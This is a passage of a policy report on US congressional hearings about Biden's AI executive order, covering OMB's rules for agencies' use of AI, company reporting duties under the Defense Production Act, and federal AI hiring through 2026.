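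Cost was a minor obstacle. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4503, AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023) put the bill's cost at $5 million through 2028, including five full-time staff. The full committee approved the bill by 39 votes to 2 two days after its introduction, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4503*, but it went no further. Mace introduced a successor with Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, on 5 June 2025, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3775* (2025). The new bill would train the same groups. BillTrack50's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025* lists no progress beyond committee.

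### Federal hiring since the hearing

OPM became more active on AI in 2024. GAO found that OPM had fully carried out its hiring tasks under Biden's executive order, including coordinating AI recruitment across agencies. OPM (2024) reported a job fair with more than 1,700 registered attendees and a list of the AI skills that civil engineers need. Ho had praised OPM for letting agencies hire AI staff directly, but warned in February that without a forecast and a job series, the "talent surge" could turn into a "talent blip".

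The government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration's early cuts fell particularly on entry-level staff. Recent AI recruits were therefore probably at risk, but it is hard to say how many left without a published 2024 count of AI employees to start from.

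OPM, which is responsible for planning the government's workforce, lost 1,235 people between December 2024 and March 2026, according to GAO, and 57 percent of them had at least 11 years of federal service. MeriTalk reports that 41 percent of OPM's employees under 30 left. OPM has still not carried out a February 2023 recommendation to write a plan for closing its own skills gaps.

The administration is now recruiting again. In December 2025, OPM announced the US Tech Force, which aims to bring in 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for its first class. In April 2026, OPM removed degree requirements from its standards for federal technology jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards* (2026). Until contract rules change too, one of Hadra's apprentices could be eligible for a government IT job but barred from doing similar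 work as a contractor.

OPM has also told agencies to prioritize technology workers, including AI specialists, in their hiring plans for fiscal 2027, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance*. CDO Magazine reports that at least 33 percent of new external hires should be early-career workers, and that agencies must test all outside candidates' technical skills and report their progress every quarter. These measures may bring in people quickly, but agencies may have trouble keeping them, since Tech Force recruits sign up for only two years.

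## Biden's AI order: rules for agencies and duties for companies

Most of Executive Order 14110 set rules for federal agencies, including how to vet and buy their own AI, but section 4.2 put reporting duties on private companies. The subcommittee's hearing on 6 December 2023 dealt mainly with the rules for agencies, and its hearing on 21 March 2024 mainly with the duties of companies. This difference in focus helps explain why the December witnesses generally praised the order while three of the four in March attacked it.

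### The draft memo, step by step

OMB director Young (2023) set out the detailed rules for agencies in the draft memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Each agency would have to name a chief AI officer within 60 days of the final memo. At large agencies, the officer would have to be a senior executive and would also be vice-chair of an AI board led by the deputy secretary. Agencies could give the job to an existing official with significant expertise in AI.

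Connolly asked Ho whom these officers should report to, and suggested the chief information officer. Ho said it depended on what resources that person had. Connolly told him to think about it when he got back to Stanford, because "org charts matter". He said that when he was helping to write an earlier law on federal technology, 24 agencies had about 250 people with the title of chief information officer. The draft required the new officers to have regular contact with the deputy secretary but did not say whom they should report to. The question did not arise at Homeland Security, because Hysen held the new post and was also chief information officer.

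Agencies then had to identify which of their AI uses affected safety or rights. OMB listed purposes it presumed to be safety-impacting, such as running dams, power grids and vehicles, and others it presumed to be rights-impacting, such as face matching, asylum decisions and detecting benefit fraud. The presumption applied if the AI would "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome. An agency's chief AI officer could overrule it after a documented risk assessment, but had to tell OMB within 30 days.

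The San Ysidro model that flagged a car carrying fentanyl would probably have counted as rights-impacting, since the list included risk assessments of people entering the country. Homeland Security would then have had until 1 August 2024 to meet these safeguards or stop using the model:

1. Write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, benefits, risks and data.
2. Test the model in realistic conditions, and have people who did not build it review the results.
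3. Train officers to interpret its flags and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
4. Monitor the model in use, with a human review at least once a year.
5. Keep it from intervening directly in high-risk decisions without human consideration.
6. Describe it in the public inventory, as far as law enforcement secrecy allowed.

Rights-impacting uses carried extra duties. The department would have had to check whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups, consult the people it affected, notify those it harmed and give them a way to appeal. Where practicable, it would also have had to let people opt out and deal with a human instead. The testing would probably have shown how often the model flags cars that turn out to be clean.

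Under the draft memo, an agency's chief AI officer could waive any safeguard that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same officer was responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so had a reason to want waivers. The safeguards did not apply to intelligence agencies, and the whole memo excluded national security systems.

### The objections in December

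Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents companies that sell technology to the government, thought the sorting rules were too vague. He told Mace that officials who were unsure what counted as meaningful influence would avoid AI to be safe, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. He wanted OMB to tie the safety category to harms such as death or serious injury, and to exempt some cybersecurity tools outright. The border model is easy to classify because its flag prompted the inspection, but it is much harder to classify a tool that summarizes a claimant's file for the clerk who decides the claim.

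Nodurft also praised OMB for inviting public comment, which it does not usually do for such memos, but said the comment period of about a month was too short. OMB reported 208 submissions in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) and defended the deadline, noting that even groups that had asked for more time sent detailed comments. Those groups might still have added more with another month.

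Kate Goodloe of BSA, a software trade association, warned that two agencies could classify the same system differently. Sometimes they should, because the draft regulated uses of AI, not products, and face matching that unlocks an employee's laptop poses different risks from face matching at the border. Her objection is stronger where two agencies use a system for the same purpose but classify it differently, because a vendor would then face different demands for the same work. She wanted NIST's framework to give agencies and vendors a common method.

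Ho called the draft "exemplary" on opportunities and risks but objected to the opt-out. He said the Postal Service has used AI to read handwritten ZIP codes since 1965, and that letting people opt out would mean hiring thousands of employees to read digits. The example does not fit the draft well, because the opt-out covered only rights-impacting AI, which sorting envelopes hardly is, and only "where practicable". Ho argued more convincingly that sending someone to a human does not guarantee a better decision, because denials of food benefits, he said, are wrong 44 percent of the time.

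Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the greater danger was that government would adopt AI too slowly. He worried that the order's "excess focus on hypothetical harms" could hold agencies back. He argued that if AI sped up drug discovery tenfold, the Food and Drug Administration could not keep up by working as it does now. Mace agreed that slow adoption was the biggest risk. She said she had learned the programming language COBOL 25 years earlier and the government was still using it.

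Rumman Chowdhury, the Democrats' witness, called AI "often a hammer in search of a nail". She proposed that before adopting AI in a high-risk setting, an agency should show that it works better than an equal investment in improving the current system. This was stricter than the draft, under which agencies would weigh an AI system's benefits against its risks but not against other ways to spend the money. Hammond, for example, blamed the long lines for unemployment benefits during the pandemic partly on state computer systems that were 50 or 60 years old. Under Chowdhury's test, an agency with such systems would have to show that adding AI would shorten the lines more than spending the same amount on replacing the computers. The test might also slow adoption, since an agency would have to estimate the results of a project it had not carried out.

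The draft's provisions on buying AI were mostly advice. Agencies should get documentation from vendors, check performance claims in the setting where they planned to use the product, and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. They should also consider contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. Nodurft wanted OMB to make clear that companies could summarize their training data instead of handing it over. The draft already allowed a description if an agency could not get the data "after a reasonable effort", but the agency could still ask for the data first. Goodloe pointed out that the government was updating five other sets of rules that affect AI purchases, and asked OMB to coordinate them.

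### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These are large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans and security measures, as well as who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

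Until Commerce set its own conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or individual calculations during training, for most models and 10^23 for models that mainly used biological sequence data. A computing cluster qualified at 10^20 operations per second if it also met a networking condition. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. A company that stopped training after ten days would have used about 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, feared that companies would limit their models to stay under it.

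Mace overstated these duties in March. According to the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), she said that developers had to notify the government if they were "even considering developing new AI systems". The duty applied only once a company had demonstrated an intent to develop a model, and it covered only potential dual-use models. She also said that companies must share the "crown jewel secrets" of their systems "on a daily basis". The order required reports "on an ongoing basis" but set no frequency, and Commerce proposed quarterly reports in a detailed draft rule in September 2024. Companies had to report who held the model weights but did not have to hand over the weights themselves.

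Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that the order required companies to submit to government-run red-teaming and signaled that they should seek permission first. Section 4.2 called for companies to report test results, but it did not require government-run red-teaming or approval before companies trained or released a model.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

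Chilson made the most detailed legal argument. He said the act exists to protect the country's ability to supply what it needs for defense and disaster recovery, but the United States already led the world in AI, so there was no shortage to fix. He added that Section 4.2 would not increase the supply of AI. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order told companies to produce, Chilson said they were documents full of sensitive information. He also argued that the president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills.

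Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that the order used a law meant to encourage production to restrain it. He quoted a letter in which 20 state attorneys general told the Commerce Department that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Mace, whose state's attorney general had signed the letter, added that the country was not at war. She said that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had "no logical sunset".

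Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, replied that Biden had used the act because Congress had not legislated, and that the act applied only to certain parts of the order. Connolly made the same case more bluntly, arguing that when one branch of government fails to act on something urgent, another has to. He said the sitting Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them naming post offices, and that none of the 28 AI bills was likely to become law.

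Congress's slowness explains why Biden acted, but it did not give him legal power under the Defense Production Act. The order itself contained a better defense, because it tied the reports to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defense. On that reading, a model that an adversary can steal or sabotage is not a dependable supply. Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the act to extract information from companies. Neither Thierer nor Chilson knew of an earlier case, but Commerce has long used section 705 of the act to make companies answer surveys about defense supply chains. This precedent helps Biden's case but does not settle it, because continuous reports on safety tests go well beyond such a survey. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the order was revoked.

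Chilson also complained that the order defined AI so broadly that it could cover everyday software, even complicated spreadsheets, and so invite agencies to regulate much of the software industry. This broad definition came from a law that Congress had already passed, which weakens his charge that Biden was usurping Congress on this point. Still, a definition that is harmless in one law can have far-reaching effects when used in another.

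Mace's practical worry was security. Hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email the year before, and Mace cited John Villasenor, a Brookings scholar who warned that the reports could become a target list for foreign spies. Turner Lee was the only witness who said she trusted Commerce to protect the data. William Timmons asked who would go to jail if a company failed to report, since the act carries criminal penalties, but neither Turner Lee nor Thierer could tell him.

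### Connolly's quotations and Mace's change of emphasis

Connolly opened the March hearing by saying that the December witnesses had unanimously backed the order. He read three quotations, attributing them to one Republican witness, "another Republican Majority witness" and "another", but the first two were both from Ho and the third was from Goodloe. He left out Ho's objection to the opt-out and Goodloe's warning that the effect of the reporting rules would depend on how Commerce carried them out.

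Connolly's broader claim is better supported. In December he had asked the panel whether the order was a good start. The transcript records a "yes" from Hammond, Ho and Chowdhury. Connolly then stated for the record that all five had agreed, and nobody corrected him. Hammond even called the focus on dual-use models "a reasonable exception" to leaving software alone.

Mace's emphasis changed more than her position did. In December she noted that Biden was invoking "extraordinary emergency powers" but did not call this illegal. She supported the measures to recruit AI experts and said that the order and draft memo mostly addressed specific high-risk uses "as opposed to regulating the technology itself", a distinction she called critical. By March she was concentrating on the part of the order that did regulate the technology itself, and said that the use of the Defense Production Act appeared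 to be "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". She was still glad that the order strengthened the government's AI workforce and its ability to contract with AI companies.

The attorneys general's letter, written between the two hearings, may have influenced her. The choice of witnesses also mattered, since the majority invited people who mostly worked on how government uses and buys technology in December and three critics of regulation in March.

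### The final memo and its replacements

A week after the March hearing, Young (2024) issued the final memo, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies now had until 1 December 2024 to apply the safeguards or stop using the AI, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency use*.

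OMB accepted some of the objections. It adjusted the definitions and the lists of uses presumed to be risky, and promised templates and shared testing information, which partly allowed for the reuse of documents that Nodurft had wanted. Chief AI officers would have to recertify their waivers every year and publish a summary of each. But OMB refused to replace its definitions with a complete list of risky uses, because the risk depends on the setting. Agencies could therefore still have the disagreements that Goodloe had predicted.

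One commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI that broke the rules. OMB answered that its authority came partly from the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. This mattered when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), because Congress still required OMB to have a memo on agencies' use of AI. The reports required from companies lost their basis, since no statute specifically required them.

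In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which kept many of its requirements. Agencies still had to have chief AI officers, publish inventories, and test and monitor their riskier systems. People could still appeal, and the officers could grant waivers. The new memo merged the rights and safety categories into a single, narrower "high-impact" category, and dropped the opt-out and the required checks for demographic disparities.

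A companion memo, M-25-22, covers purchasing. It still addresses dependence on one vendor and the use of government data for training, and it adds a preference for American AI. In December 2025, OMB told agencies to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into contracts for large language models. These appear to be the main rules still in force in late 2026. The high-impact category, at least, was still in use that September.

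Chairing a full committee hearing on 5 June 2025, Mace said she was relieved that Trump had rescinded the order on his first day. She did not mention that the order included the workforce and contracting measures she had praised. She also said that her subcommittee had held "multiple hearings on the disastrous impacts of overreaching policies", according to the House Oversight Committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of her four hearings on AI in government, only the one in March 2024 fits that description.

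The government has since resumed asking AI companies for early information, but companies can now decline, which they could not do under section 4.2 of Biden's order. Under an order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier outline would have allowed 90 days, and the final text explicitly rules out licensing, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. Developers that take part let officials examine the model itself, whereas Biden's order required only reports about it.
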